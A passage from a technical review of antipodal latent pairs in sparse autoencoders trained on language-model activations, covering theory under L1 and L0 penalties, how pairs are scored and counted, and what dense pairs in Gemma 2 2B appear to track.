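These results describe the best possible codes, which an ordinary encoder cannot always compute. It can compute them if all decoder directions are perpendicular, and in some other cases where no two directions have a positive dot product. A dictionary of antipodal pairs along perpendicular axes has no positive dot products between directions, but it can hold only 4,096 latents in 2,048 dimensions. The offset is a single vector of 2,048 numbers, so it cannot match every variable's median when there are more variables than dimensions.

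Dorrell checked one consequence of the theory on an L1 autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At a local optimum, the angle between any two latents limits how their activations can be related. For two exactly opposite latents, each latent's largest activation while the other is off must be at least twice its average activation over all tokens. Dorrell tested the general condition on about 14 million ordered pairs of latents and found no violations. When the same autoencoder ran on activations from layer 4, which it was not trained on, 146 pairs violated the condition. The test can therefore fail, but many suboptimal dictionaries would also pass it, so passing does not show that a dictionary is optimal.

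The larger gap is that the proofs assume an L1 penalty, which several autoencoders do not use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced L1 with an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, to avoid the shrinkage by λ described above. More recently, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used an L0 penalty in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used one in its collection for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Even the pairs that Dorrell set out to explain come from autoencoders with JumpReLU or TopK, to which the proofs do not apply.

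### Pairs under an L0 penalty

No published theorem fills this gap, but the one-dimensional case can be worked out directly. Let c be the fixed penalty for an active latent. A token at distance r from the offset adds r² to the loss if no latent is active. If one is active, the token adds only c, because this penalty doesn't shrink the activation and the reconstruction can be exact. Activating a latent therefore lowers the loss when r exceeds √c, and beyond that distance the token's loss stays at c. Training a JumpReLU threshold aims for the same balance. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the expected loss stops changing with the threshold when the extra reconstruction error from switching off the latent on tokens at the threshold equals the penalty saved.

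The same mathematics appears in work on outliers. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, give every data point its own shift, positive or negative, and penalise the shifts so that most are zero. One can read the shift as the difference z₊ − z₋ of a pair, and the centre of the unshifted data as the offset. With an L1 penalty the centre minimises Huber's loss, so distant points still influence it, but hard thresholding, which corresponds to L0, removes the influence of points beyond the threshold. On an artificial dataset of 75 points with ten true outliers, the L1 method flagged four good points and no outliers, while hard thresholding flagged all ten outliers and no good points.

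For an autoencoder, this suggests that under an L0 penalty the offset settles where tokens are concentrated rather than at the median. Tokens that activate a latent have no error, so the best offset is the mean of the inactive tokens, and the loss is low when there are many of them. If tokens are concentrated in the middle of the range, others remain on both sides, and a pair represents those with the lowest L0 penalty. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, an offset at the centre leaves 38% of tokens inactive, and each latent of the pair is active on 31%. A single latent with the offset at −2 would be active on 93%. For the variable with values −2, 0 and 3, the pair is active on 10% of tokens in total and the single latent on 95%.

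The two penalties give different results when values are not concentrated at the centre. If all values from −1 to 1 are equally common, an L0 penalty gives the same loss for a pair around 0 as for one latent whose offset is √c above the lowest value, but the single latent uses only one dictionary entry. The one-sided quantity that is 0 on 30% of tokens is concentrated at 0, so L0 favours one latent that is active on nearly 70%. L1 favours a pair in both cases. If this reasoning is right, a pair in an L0 dictionary is somewhat better evidence of a resting value between two extremes than a pair in an L1 dictionary.

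Actual training may not find the arrangement with the lowest loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the L0 penalty provides a gradient only for the thresholds, so all other parameters learn only from reconstruction error. The offset could therefore remain in a smaller cluster of values near where it started. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but when all k places are full, an active latent excludes the next latent in line, which would have reduced the error. The size of that lost reduction differs from token to token, and a shifted latent would incur it on every resting token.

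Designers can also penalise dense latents directly. McDougall and colleagues combined their L0 penalty, which pulls the number of active latents towards a target, with a second penalty on latents that are active very often. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that this prevented high-frequency latents from forming. Such a penalty would apply to a pair for an evenly distributed variable, with each half active on up to 50% of tokens. A pair whose halves are each active on only 5% of tokens would probably be rare enough to avoid it.

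## How are pairs counted, and how often do they appear?

Counting the antipodal pairs in a trained dictionary requires comparing its latents with one another. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs, too many to inspect individually, so researchers need a score that is high for opposed latents and low for the rest. Sun and colleagues use the antipodality score for this.

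### The antipodality score

For latent i, the score is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(encᵢ, encⱼ) × cos(decᵢ, decⱼ)

where enc and dec are a latent's encoder and decoder directions. One computes the two cosines between latent i and each of the other 16,383 latents, multiplies them, and keeps the largest product.

The score is a product, so it is high only when both cosines are large in magnitude. Cosines of −0.95 and −0.95 give 0.90, but −0.95 and −0.10 give only 0.095. If one cosine is positive and the other negative, the product is negative and will not be the maximum. Since no cosine exceeds 1 in magnitude, a score above 0.9 guarantees that both cosines are above 0.9 in magnitude and have the same sign. A middling score constrains the cosines less. For example, 0.5 could come from two cosines of −0.71, or from one of −1 and one of −0.5.

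Near-duplicates also score high, so Sun and colleagues looked at the signs of the cosines too. However, they used only each latent's largest cosine by absolute value, which can miss duplicates. If two latents point in nearly the same direction and a third points in nearly the opposite direction, all three score close to 1. The duplicates go undetected if each one's cosine with the third latent is slightly larger in absolute value than their cosine with each other. Anyone counting pairs could avoid this problem by accepting a product only when both cosines are negative.

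The number of high-scoring latents is also not always twice the number of pairs. In the same example, both upward latents have the downward one as their partner, so all three latents on that line score highly.

### What chance would produce

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. In that many dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. The most negative cosine between a random direction and 16,383 others is usually near −0.08. The resulting score depends on how similar the encoder and decoder are, but it stays below 0.01 even if they are identical. A score of 0.9 requires two cosines of about −0.95, roughly 45 standard deviations from zero.

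Trained directions are not random, however. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and latents may crowd into the subspace where they vary most, making large cosines more common. If all 16,384 directions lay in a subspace of only 50 dimensions, a typical latent's most opposed partner would have a cosine of about −0.5, for a score of roughly 0.25. For chance alone to give a typical latent a partner at −0.95, all the directions would have to lie in a subspace of about eight dimensions. So crowding might explain a score of 0.2 or 0.3, but it can't plausibly explain one of 0.9.

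### Pairs among dense latents

Sun and colleagues studied an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for the Gemma 2 models. They found that most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, but they give no exact percentages. Across the dictionary, the score rises strongly with activation density.

They repeated the measurement on three more autoencoders:

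- a TopK autoencoder that they trained on layer 11 of GPT-2 small
- a TopK autoencoder that they trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B
- a JumpReLU autoencoder from Gemma Scope for layer 16 of the same model

In all three, dense latents again cluster at high scores. The trend therefore does not depend on one model or activation function, although neither function can produce negative activations. Layers 11 and 25 are the last layers of their models, and Sun and colleagues report that dense latents become more numerous in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B. Pairs also appear in earlier layers. The paper names 13 pairs in Gemma 2 2B, at layers 2, 12, 13, 14, 16, 17 and 25.

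There is less evidence on how dictionary width affects the number of pairs. At layer 12, Sun and colleagues looked for dense latents aligned with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. An antipodal pair usually covers this direction, and changing the dictionary size or L0 did not remove these latents or add many more. This shows that one kind of pair persists when the width changes, but it does not give the number of pairs at each width.

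Few latents are involved. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues identify 21 dense latents that promote or suppress words beginning with a particular letter. They put these at 20% of all dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Even if all of these were paired, there would be only about 52 pairs. Some may have no partner, because scores range from low to high in the wider group of 114 letter latents, most of which are sparse.

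An earlier workshop paper by Stolfo and colleagues also reported that dense latents typically emerge as nearly antipodal pairs. This is only weak confirmation, because its three authors also wrote the later paper. A replication with exact counts by an unconnected group would be more useful than another plot of the same trend.

### No census of sparse latents

Since the score rises with density, most sparse latents must score lower than the dense ones, but most pairs could still be sparse. Sparse latents outnumber dense ones by more than 150 to 1 at layer 25. If just 1% of them scored above 0.9, that would be about 163 latents, more than all the dense latents combined, yet they would hardly affect the overall correlation.

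Nobody appears to have published a full count of pairs among sparse latents, in very wide dictionaries, in autoencoders for newer models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3, or in autoencoders trained on vision models. Computing time is not the obstacle, because for 16,384 latents the whole calculation is two matrix multiplications, which take a modern graphics processor about a second. The weights of many autoencoders are also public.

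How much space signed latents would save depends on the share of features that come in opposed pairs. Wieciech and colleagues had to treat this share as unknown because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. They found that between 4% and 77% of signed latents use both signs, but this figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of features in opposed pairs.

A census would also test a part of the theory that dense latents cannot test. Dorrell takes the trend with density as agreement between theory and experiment, but the theory also predicts pairs for quantities that rest in the middle of their range on nearly all tokens. Both latents of such a pair would be sparse. If a census found hardly any pairs like that, models might seldom store rare two-sided quantities along a single line, or the pairs might exist in a form that the antipodality score does not detect.

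### Are the two latents ever active together?

The score uses only the weights. If two latents are halves of one quantity, they should also activate on different tokens. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most dense latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction and is never active on the same token.

Opposed encoders do not guarantee this. Suppose that two latents have encoder directions w and −w, encoder offsets p and q, and JumpReLU thresholds θ₁ and θ₂. The first is active when w·x + p > θ₁, and the second when −w·x + q > θ₂. Both conditions hold when

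θ₁ − p < w·x < q − θ₂

No value of w·x activates both latents if p + q is at most θ₁ + θ₂. If p + q is larger, both latents are active over a middle range of w·x and partly cancel each other. Real encoders are also not exactly opposite. At a cosine of −0.95, the second encoder, scaled to unit length, has a component of about 0.31 at right angles to the first, and a token with a large component in that direction could activate both latents.

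The strength of this check depends on the latents' density. If two unrelated latents were each active on 30% of tokens, they would coincide on about 9% of tokens, or 90,000 times in a million, so never coinciding is strong evidence of a connection. Two unrelated latents with a density of 0.2% would coincide only about four times in a million tokens, so finding no overlap in a sample of 100,000 would be little evidence of a connection. Sun and colleagues measured latent densities in their TopK autoencoders over 100 million tokens. In a sample of that size, the sparser pair would coincide about 400 times, enough for the check to work on sparse latents too. A lack of overlap would still be weaker evidence for sparse latents than for dense ones, because sparse latents are often active on different kinds of text.

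The same workshop paper found that training from different random weights produces much the same subspace of dense latents but different individual latents. The pairs counted in one autoencoder may therefore lie along different lines in another training run. A careful count would cover several runs and report how much the number of pairs varies.

### Where the score can mislead

A cutoff of 0.9 is strict. If a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ from exact opposition to its partner by the same angle, the score is the square of that angle's cosine:

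| Angle from exact opposition | Score |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 18° | 0.90 |
| 30° | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.25 |

This matters when several latents share one side of a quantity. Suppose a latent along d represents high values, and low values always occur with one of two other concepts, whose directions e₁ and e₂ are orthogonal to d and to each other. The dictionary might contain latents along −d + e₁ and −d + e₂. Each is 45° from −d, so the latent along d scores only 0.5 with either one. With a cutoff of 0.9, a researcher would count three unpaired latents, although together they cover both sides of one quantity.

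Dead latents, which are never active on the test data, can make the count of pairs too high or too low. A dead latent still has weights, and if they happen to point opposite a working latent's, the pair scores high even though only one side is in use. A pair can also be missing because the latent that would have covered the low side of a variable died early in training, before its weights reached the right direction, leaving the high side without a partner. Wieciech and colleagues report that about 63% of latents were dead in one Gated autoencoder design on the residual stream of Pythia-1B, at an L0 of about 125. A count should exclude dead latents and be reported with the number excluded.

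The score can also be low for two latents whose decoder directions are exactly opposite. An encoder direction may tilt away from its decoder direction, for example to avoid responding to other latents that overlap with it. If each encoder has a cosine of 0.75 with its own decoder, and the two encoders tilt in unrelated directions, the cosine between the encoders is about

−(0.75 × 0.75) = −0.56

and the score is 0.56, even though the decoder cosine is −1. If sparse latents tend to have more tilted encoders than dense ones, part of the trend with density would come from the tilt. Reporting the two cosines separately for every latent would help to settle this.

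Some designs, such as the Gated autoencoders of Wieciech and colleagues, use each latent's normalized decoder direction as its encoder direction. The encoder and decoder cosines are then always equal, so the score is the decoder cosine squared. The same cutoff can therefore give a higher count in these designs than in one with separate encoder directions, even if the decoder directions are equally opposed.

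### One latent matched to two opposed features

Ignoring the sign of a cosine also causes problems in tests of whether an autoencoder recovers known features. Researchers train the autoencoder on a toy model with known feature directions, and count a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and some decoder direction is at least 0.90. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked whether the matched latents are active when their features are present.

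The toy model compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is independent of the others, is zero on 95% of inputs, and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1. The model drops 10 features and represents the other 22, some of them as pairs in nearly opposite directions. For example, the cosine is −0.9998 between features 1 and 8 and −0.9999 between features 0 and 5. These pairs are cases of packing, since the features are independent.

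Bal trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents each on the toy model's activations. By the absolute cosine test, the one with k = 4 recovered all 22 features, and the deliberately poor one with k = 13 recovered 18. Bal then presented each feature alone on 500 inputs. In the first autoencoder, latent 78 was the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8. It was active every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was, although the absolute value of its cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997. Latent 22 behaved the same way with features 0 and 5. The second autoencoder had three such latents. The five cases came from three distinct pairs of features. They included every recovered feature whose matched latent was never active when the feature was present.

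The abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, for the poor autoencoder. This comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched latents were never active, but only one of those 17 matches had passed the 0.90 cutoff. The later run, with 3 failures among 18 recovered features, is a better measure of how often the cosine test is wrong.

Bal's reported errors are evidence against the paper's claim that the autoencoder learned a single latent for each shared line. The toy model has to return each feature at its original size, which requires a feature direction of length about 1. A feature present on 5% of inputs, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, would therefore add about 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.017 to the average squared error if no latent reconstructed it. Two missing features would add about 0.033. For autoencoders with k = 4, Bal reports a total error of only about 0.011, averaged over three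 earlier training runs.

Other latents must therefore reconstruct features 5 and 8. The simplest possibility is that each line has a second latent pointing the other way, so that the dictionary contains ordinary antipodal pairs. Bal's matching rule would not reveal these pairs, because it matches each feature only to the latent with the largest absolute cosine. Features 1 and 8 lie on almost the same line, so the latent closest to that line will usually be the best match for both. Matching by signed cosine would show whether the line has a second latent.

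Bal also forced the matched latents to take negative values, which their activation function never produces. Setting latent 78 below zero raised the toy model's output for feature 8 by about 310 times the average change in the other features. Across the five cases, this ratio ranged from 143 to 310. So one decoder direction can represent both features if its coefficient can have either sign, although in normal use the latent is active for only one of them.

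A smaller test on a real model is harder to interpret. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and defined each concept's direction as the difference between the average activations on eight prompts about it and on eight other prompts. In a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small, only seven concepts matched a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents was never active when its concept was present. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive cosines for some and negative cosines for others. The absolute values of these cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.70, which is too low to show that any two of the concepts have opposite directions, since two concepts with cosines of 0.70 and −0.70 to the same latent could still be at right angles.

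## What do the frequently active pairs in language models track?

Most of the evidence on what these pairs represent concerns dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. For years, researchers doubted that such latents represented anything. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the company's interpretability team often assumed that dense latents' activations were noise. If that were right, dense pairs would reveal something about how autoencoders train but little about the language model.

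### Are dense pairs an artifact of training?

Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They took the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a trained autoencoder, set the part of every activation vector inside it to zero, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they trained another after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They used dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

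At both sizes, few dense latents appeared after the dense subspace was removed. Removing the other latents' subspace did not have this effect. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, for example as a catch-all for leftover error, the new autoencoder should have formed them again in the remaining dimensions. Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training does not remove them.

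The control matches the number of latents but not the amount of variation removed. The dense latents probably span fewer dimensions than the control set, because the two latents in a pair lie along the same line. But activations vary much more along those dimensions. A stricter control would remove sparse latents until the same amount of variation was gone.

*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by a different research group (Deng, Jin and colleagues), later reached a similar conclusion by another method. The group gave the autoencoder a second route to its reconstruction, a linear component limited to 24 dimensions, with no sparsity requirement. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The component also matters to the language model, since removing it multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5. Removing the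 top 24 principal components, which span almost the same subspace, multiplied the loss by 2.8.

The activations therefore contain directions along which most tokens differ from the resting value. But both experiments treat the dense subspace as a whole. Many different sets of directions span the same subspace, so neither experiment can show that a particular pair's line corresponds to one variable.

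Whether an autoencoder should suppress dense latents depends partly on what they track. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Rajamanoharan and two co-authors described a penalty that suppresses them. A reader objected that dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them into rarer latents could make them easier to label but move the dictionary further from the model's own features.

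### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents with automated tests, using autoencoders from Gemma Scope at every layer of the model.

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation with the distance from a boundary in the text | above 0.4 in magnitude |
| Meaningful words | how well the type of word predicts whether the latent is active | AUC above 0.75 |
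| Null space | share of the encoder direction in the ten directions that affect next-token scores least | above 0.2 |
| First principal component | cosine with the direction of greatest variation | above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | share of changes under steering that go the intended way | above 0.75 |
| First letter | share of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, with the same initial | at least 90% |

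Only the context-binding test examines pairs. The other tests classify one latent at a time, so a latent can pass even if its partner does not represent the other half of the same quantity.

### Position in the text

For the position test, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model. They measured how far each activation vector lay along a latent's decoder direction, and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare this with the number of tokens since the last period, the last newline and the start of the text. The correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, even if not in a straight line, and 0 if it tends neither to rise nor to fall.

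The correlations use the projection x · d rather than the latent's activation, which is zero on half the line or more. The projection can have either sign, so it covers the whole line that a pair shares. If two decoder directions are exactly opposite, their projections are exact negatives, so a correlation of 0.5 for one latent implies −0.5 for the other. A high correlation means that one graded quantity tends to increase from one end of the line to the other, as a single variable should.

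At layer 5, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, 8680 to the beginnings of paragraphs, and 697 to position in the whole text. Latent 8680 does not respond to newlines that the researchers inserted only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. Sentence and paragraph latents are common before layer 10, while whole-text position latents occur throughout the model.

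Distance from a boundary is never negative, however, so a pair can only divide it into "nearer than usual" and "farther than usual". The median rule predicts this kind of split for a common one-sided quantity. In texts of equal length, every distance from the start is equally common, so no distance is an obvious resting value. The cutoff is also lenient, since a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in rank. Other influences may therefore act along the same line. Latent 4341, for instance, is especially active on topic sentences.

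### Meaningful words and function words

In the first few layers, many dense latents depend on the type of word. Sun and colleagues recorded activations on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with each word's part of speech labeled. Single categories such as "verb" predicted the latents poorly, but a broader category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted many of them better, with an AUC of about 0.8.

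AUC measures how well one variable predicts another. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Here both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no, so AUC is the average of the share of a latent's active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of its inactive tokens that are not. An AUC of 0.8 could mean that both shares are 80%.

In the layer 2 example that Sun and colleagues show, latent 15089 is active on words that carry much of the meaning. Its partner, 13092, is active on function words, such as "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns, which the test counts as meaningful. The line seems to order words by something that overlaps with the distinction between meaningful words and function words but doesn't match it.

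One latent is enough to represent a variable with only two values, so the existence of a pair here also suggests that the variable is either a graded quantity or a distinction among at least three groups of words.

### A pair that tracks the model's uncertainty

The combined activation of latents 13748 and 14325, a pair at layer 25, correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so it is low when the model is confident and high when many tokens are plausible.

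The model multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score. Some directions in the vector hardly affect any score, and researchers call the subspace they span the null space, although the effect isn't exactly zero. At layer 25, 99.6% of latents have less than 0.2 of their encoder direction in the ten weakest of these directions. A random direction would have about 0.07. Three quarters of the remaining latents, which number about 65, are dense, and these dense latents make up 40% of all those at that layer.

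Directions with almost no effect on the scores can still affect confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Stolfo and other co-authors, identified neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B that write mainly to the null space. These neurons change how confident the model is without changing which token it predicts. They do this through normalization. Before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual vector to a standard size, so a larger component in the null space makes the other components smaller.

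Suppose that the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 6 and the part in the null space has length 8. The whole vector then has length 10, since 6² + 8² = 10², and dividing it by its length reduces the part that affects the scores to 0.6. If the null-space part shrinks to 4.5, the whole vector has length 7.5, and the same division gives 0.8 instead. Every difference between scores grows by a third. If the scores of two candidate tokens differed by 1.8, they now differ by 2.4, and the probability of the leading token rises from 86% to 92%. The entropy falls from 0.41 to 0.29, using natural logarithms.

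Sun and colleagues tested whether the pair works this way. On 10,000 tokens, they set the component of the residual stream along latent 14325's decoder direction to its value in the decoder offset, which erases the information stored along that line. The entropy fell much more than when they did the same for 50 randomly chosen latents. They then repeated the intervention with the normalization factor frozen at its original value. The effect shrank substantially, so much of it passes through normalization, as the mechanism requires.

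This is better evidence than a correlation because the intervention changes what the model does, and it acts on the whole line rather than on one latent. But it does not show that the two ends of the line have opposite effects. Normalization depends on the square of the null-space component, so values of 8 and −8 would affect entropy equally. Entropy can rise steadily from one end of the line to the other only if the component stays on one side of zero, with the decoder offset inside its range. The pair would then divide up a quantity that never changes sign, much like distance from the start of a text.

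One could check this by moving the component up and down from the offset in small steps and measuring the entropy at each step. Knowing how the paper combines the two activations would also help, but the paper does not specify this. A correlation between entropy and the difference z₊ − z₋ would support the idea that one quantity varies along the line, while a correlation with the sum would mean that entropy depends on the distance from the resting value in either direction.

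Other null-space latents had hardly any effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of them may track attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of their content.

### The first principal component

Using two latents for the direction along which activations vary most could help an autoencoder, since an error there would add heavily to the reconstruction loss. Stolfo and colleagues reported in their workshop paper that dense latents align with principal directions of variance. The later paper limits this result to the pair that covers the first principal component, whose cosine with it is above 0.75. Other dense latents have little of their length in even the top five components, so reconstructing the directions of greatest variance cannot explain dense latents in general.

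The pair behaves geometrically as a single line, but nobody has found a clear meaning for it, and it need not have one. Several unrelated causes can together produce the variance along one line. Also, at a cosine of 0.75, only 56% of a latent's squared length lies along the component.

The decoder offset b_dec, a constant added to every reconstruction, may explain some of these lines. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues found a group of very dense latents whose decoder directions are nearly parallel or antiparallel to b_dec. A latent pointing along the offset adds to this common component and one pointing against it subtracts from it, so such a pair would track how much more or less of the component a token has than usual.

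### Pairs whose meaning changes with the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long runs of consecutive tokens. When the text moves to another topic or person, their partners often become active instead. One example is the pair from the casino and healthcare texts, latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12. Sun and colleagues call these latents context-binding because they appear to bind to the main ideas of whatever text the model is processing.

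They first asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, to explain latent 7541 from five passages on which it was active. When all five came from the same text, the explanations named specific subjects, such as the *Beautiful Creatures* book series or the band Greta Van Fleet. When the passages came from different texts, the explanations named vague themes, such as lists of related items or being in control.

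Explanations based on one text will tend to be specific for any latent, so Sun and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, in which they changed the activations while the model was writing. For each pair, they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens that ended at a line break, and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent had been active.
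2. They let the model continue the text without interference. The Gemini model judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
3. They generated two more continuations, one steered toward each latent. At each new token, they erased the activation vector's component in the subspace of the pair and added the chosen latent's direction, at twice the strength it had shown earlier in that text.
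4. The Gemini model judged the steered continuations in the same way.

A continuation may resemble one latent's phrases even without steering, so a match after steering would be weak evidence that steering caused it. Sun and colleagues therefore counted flips, the cases in which steering changed the judgment, and calculated the share that went in the intended direction. That share would be about half if the direction of steering made no difference. It was 81.5% for latents 15275 and 11449 at layer 13, and 76.5% for latents 14906 and 14599 at layer 12. Sun and colleagues plotted only pairs with at least 40 flips. With 40 flips, a share of 75% or more would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

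They then had the continuations judged against phrases from other texts that had activated the same latents. The table gives the share of "unclear" judgments for some of the 11 highest-scoring pairs.

| Layer | Pair | Phrases from the same text | Phrases from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7541 and 2009 | 4.3% | 71.1% |
| 13 | 15275 and 11449 | 2.9% | 70.4% |
| 13 | 12613 and 7655 | 2.8% | 53.1% |
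| 14 | 11575 and 2411 | 4.7% | 79.8% |
| 16 | 2889 and 8811 | 2.4% | 66.5% |

Across all 11 pairs, the share ranged from 2.4% to 5.1% with phrases from the same text and from 53.1% to 79.8% with phrases from other texts.

If a pair had fixed meanings, say "sports" at one end and "politics" at the other, steering toward the first latent would produce text about sports, which a judge could match to sports passages from any document. Steering with the context-binding pairs brings back a specific subject from the current text, but the judge usually cannot match the result to what the same latent responded to elsewhere. This suggests that the model uses the line between the two latents as a kind of register, whose ends separate two subjects in one text and two others in the next.

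Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each end may instead have a constant meaning too abstract for the judge to recognize. Phrases from the same text would also be easier to match to its continuation even if the latent's meaning never changed, because they share names and vocabulary with it. Running the same comparison on pairs with known, fixed meanings would show how much of the gap comes from this shared wording.

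Frequently active pairs may also track topics, since the dense subspace that Deng and colleagues studied at layer 12 seems to hold a good deal of information about them. When they removed this 24-dimensional component, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the topic of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, dropped from 98.7% to chance. Removing 2,048 sparse latents related to the topics barely changed the accuracy.

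If each topic has a fixed position in that subspace, almost any line through it will place two topics at different points. One document might have casinos toward one end and buyers toward the other, while a document on healthcare and a press conference would divide along the same line. The line's meaning would appear to change from text to text, even though every topic kept its position and the model had no register. One could distinguish the two accounts by testing whether a topic such as healthcare falls toward the same end of the line in every document that mentions it.

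On either account, the pair has a consistent geometry and steering along it affects the model's output, but neither latent has a label that holds across texts. Labels based on a few passages from one document would be wrong for the next.

### First-letter latents and dense features without partners

A dense latent can have a clear function without belonging to a pair. For example, the first-letter latents at layer 25 promote or suppress next tokens according to their first letter. Latent 15287 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Other latents are narrower, such as latent 357, which is specific to tokens that begin with "br" and is active on only 0.6% of tokens.

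These latents all serve the same kind of function, but their antipodality scores range from low to high. Differences in density do not fully explain this range. Sun and colleagues attribute those differences to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a broad feature such as "begins with B" into narrower ones. The low scores are unsurprising if the quantity represented is one-sided, as a signal to write a word beginning with R could well be.

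Anthropic also found no antipodal pairs among the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the model's layers from their input instead of reconstructing a single vector. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten features, many of them related to grammar or punctuation. One feature was active where a sentence was unlikely to end and another where a sentence or clause might end. Their meanings are nearly opposite, but the cosine between their decoder directions was only −0.14.

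Anthropic points out that there is no reason to expect the same geometry in transcoders, because two transcoder features with opposite directions would be two computations with opposite effects, not two halves of a line. The result therefore isn't evidence against the autoencoder pairs, but it shows that a dense feature can be interpretable without a partner.

### Do the pairs lie along the model's own axes?

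Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features and do not represent a dense quantity. Some latents pass more than one test, and the researchers assign these to a class by a fixed order of priority.

The dense latents could span the right subspace while their directions, even those of the explained pairs, are mixtures of the directions the model uses. Suppose the model stores two signed quantities, a and b, along perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂. A dictionary could have one pair along each of these directions, or one along each diagonal, (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2. The amounts along the diagonals would be (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the reconstruction would be equally good.

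Sparsity chooses correctly between the two when the quantities are rare. If only a differs from zero, the first dictionary needs one active latent and a total activation of |a|, while the diagonal one needs two and a total of 1.41|a|. For dense quantities, this advantage can disappear. When a and b both differ from zero, each dictionary usually has two active latents, so an L0 penalty hardly distinguishes them. Under an L1 penalty, the totals are

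along d₁ and d₂: |a| + |b|

along the diagonals: √2 × max(|a|, |b|)

If a and b are independent and take all values from −1 to 1 equally often, the first total averages 1 and the second about 0.94, so the penalty is lower for the wrong axes. If both quantities follow the same bell curve, the averages are equal and the penalty does not distinguish between the two sets of axes. In all of these cases the dictionary contains two perfect antipodal pairs, so a high antipodality score cannot be used to tell whether a line represents one quantity or a mixture.

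Position latents that correlate strongly with the distance from the last period also tend to correlate with the distance from the last newline. Periods and newlines often occur together, which explains part of the overlap, but Sun and colleagues note that a latent may also combine the two distances.

The differences between training runs reported in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggest the same thing. The runs share a dense subspace but not its individual latents, as one would expect if the data determined the subspace but only partly determined the axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes the same pattern for autoencoder latents in general: latents that differ between runs tend to lie in subspaces that recur. In an artificial dataset with known features, training recovered the subspace of some features but not their individual directions. The unstable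 latents in that study mostly respond to rare surface patterns and contribute little to the reconstruction, so they differ from dense pairs in other respects. A more direct test for dense pairs would be to repeat the entropy experiment on several training runs and check whether each one contains a pair along the same line as 13748 and 14325.

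## What changes when a latent may be negative?

If antipodal pairs exist only because latent activations cannot be negative, the pairs should disappear when an autoencoder allows negative activations. Two research groups have built such autoencoders. Their results test this explanation and show the advantages and disadvantages of using one latent to represent two opposite directions.

### Keeping the largest activations of either sign

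Zhu and colleagues changed one step of the TopK design. Their encoder computes a pre-activation uᵢ for each latent as usual, and a function they call AbsTopK then keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, signs included:

zᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest absolute values

zᵢ = 0 otherwise

For the pre-activations 4, 0.3 and −5 used earlier, with k = 1, TopK returns 4, 0 and 0, but AbsTopK returns 0, 0 and −5. With k = 2, AbsTopK returns 4, 0 and −5.

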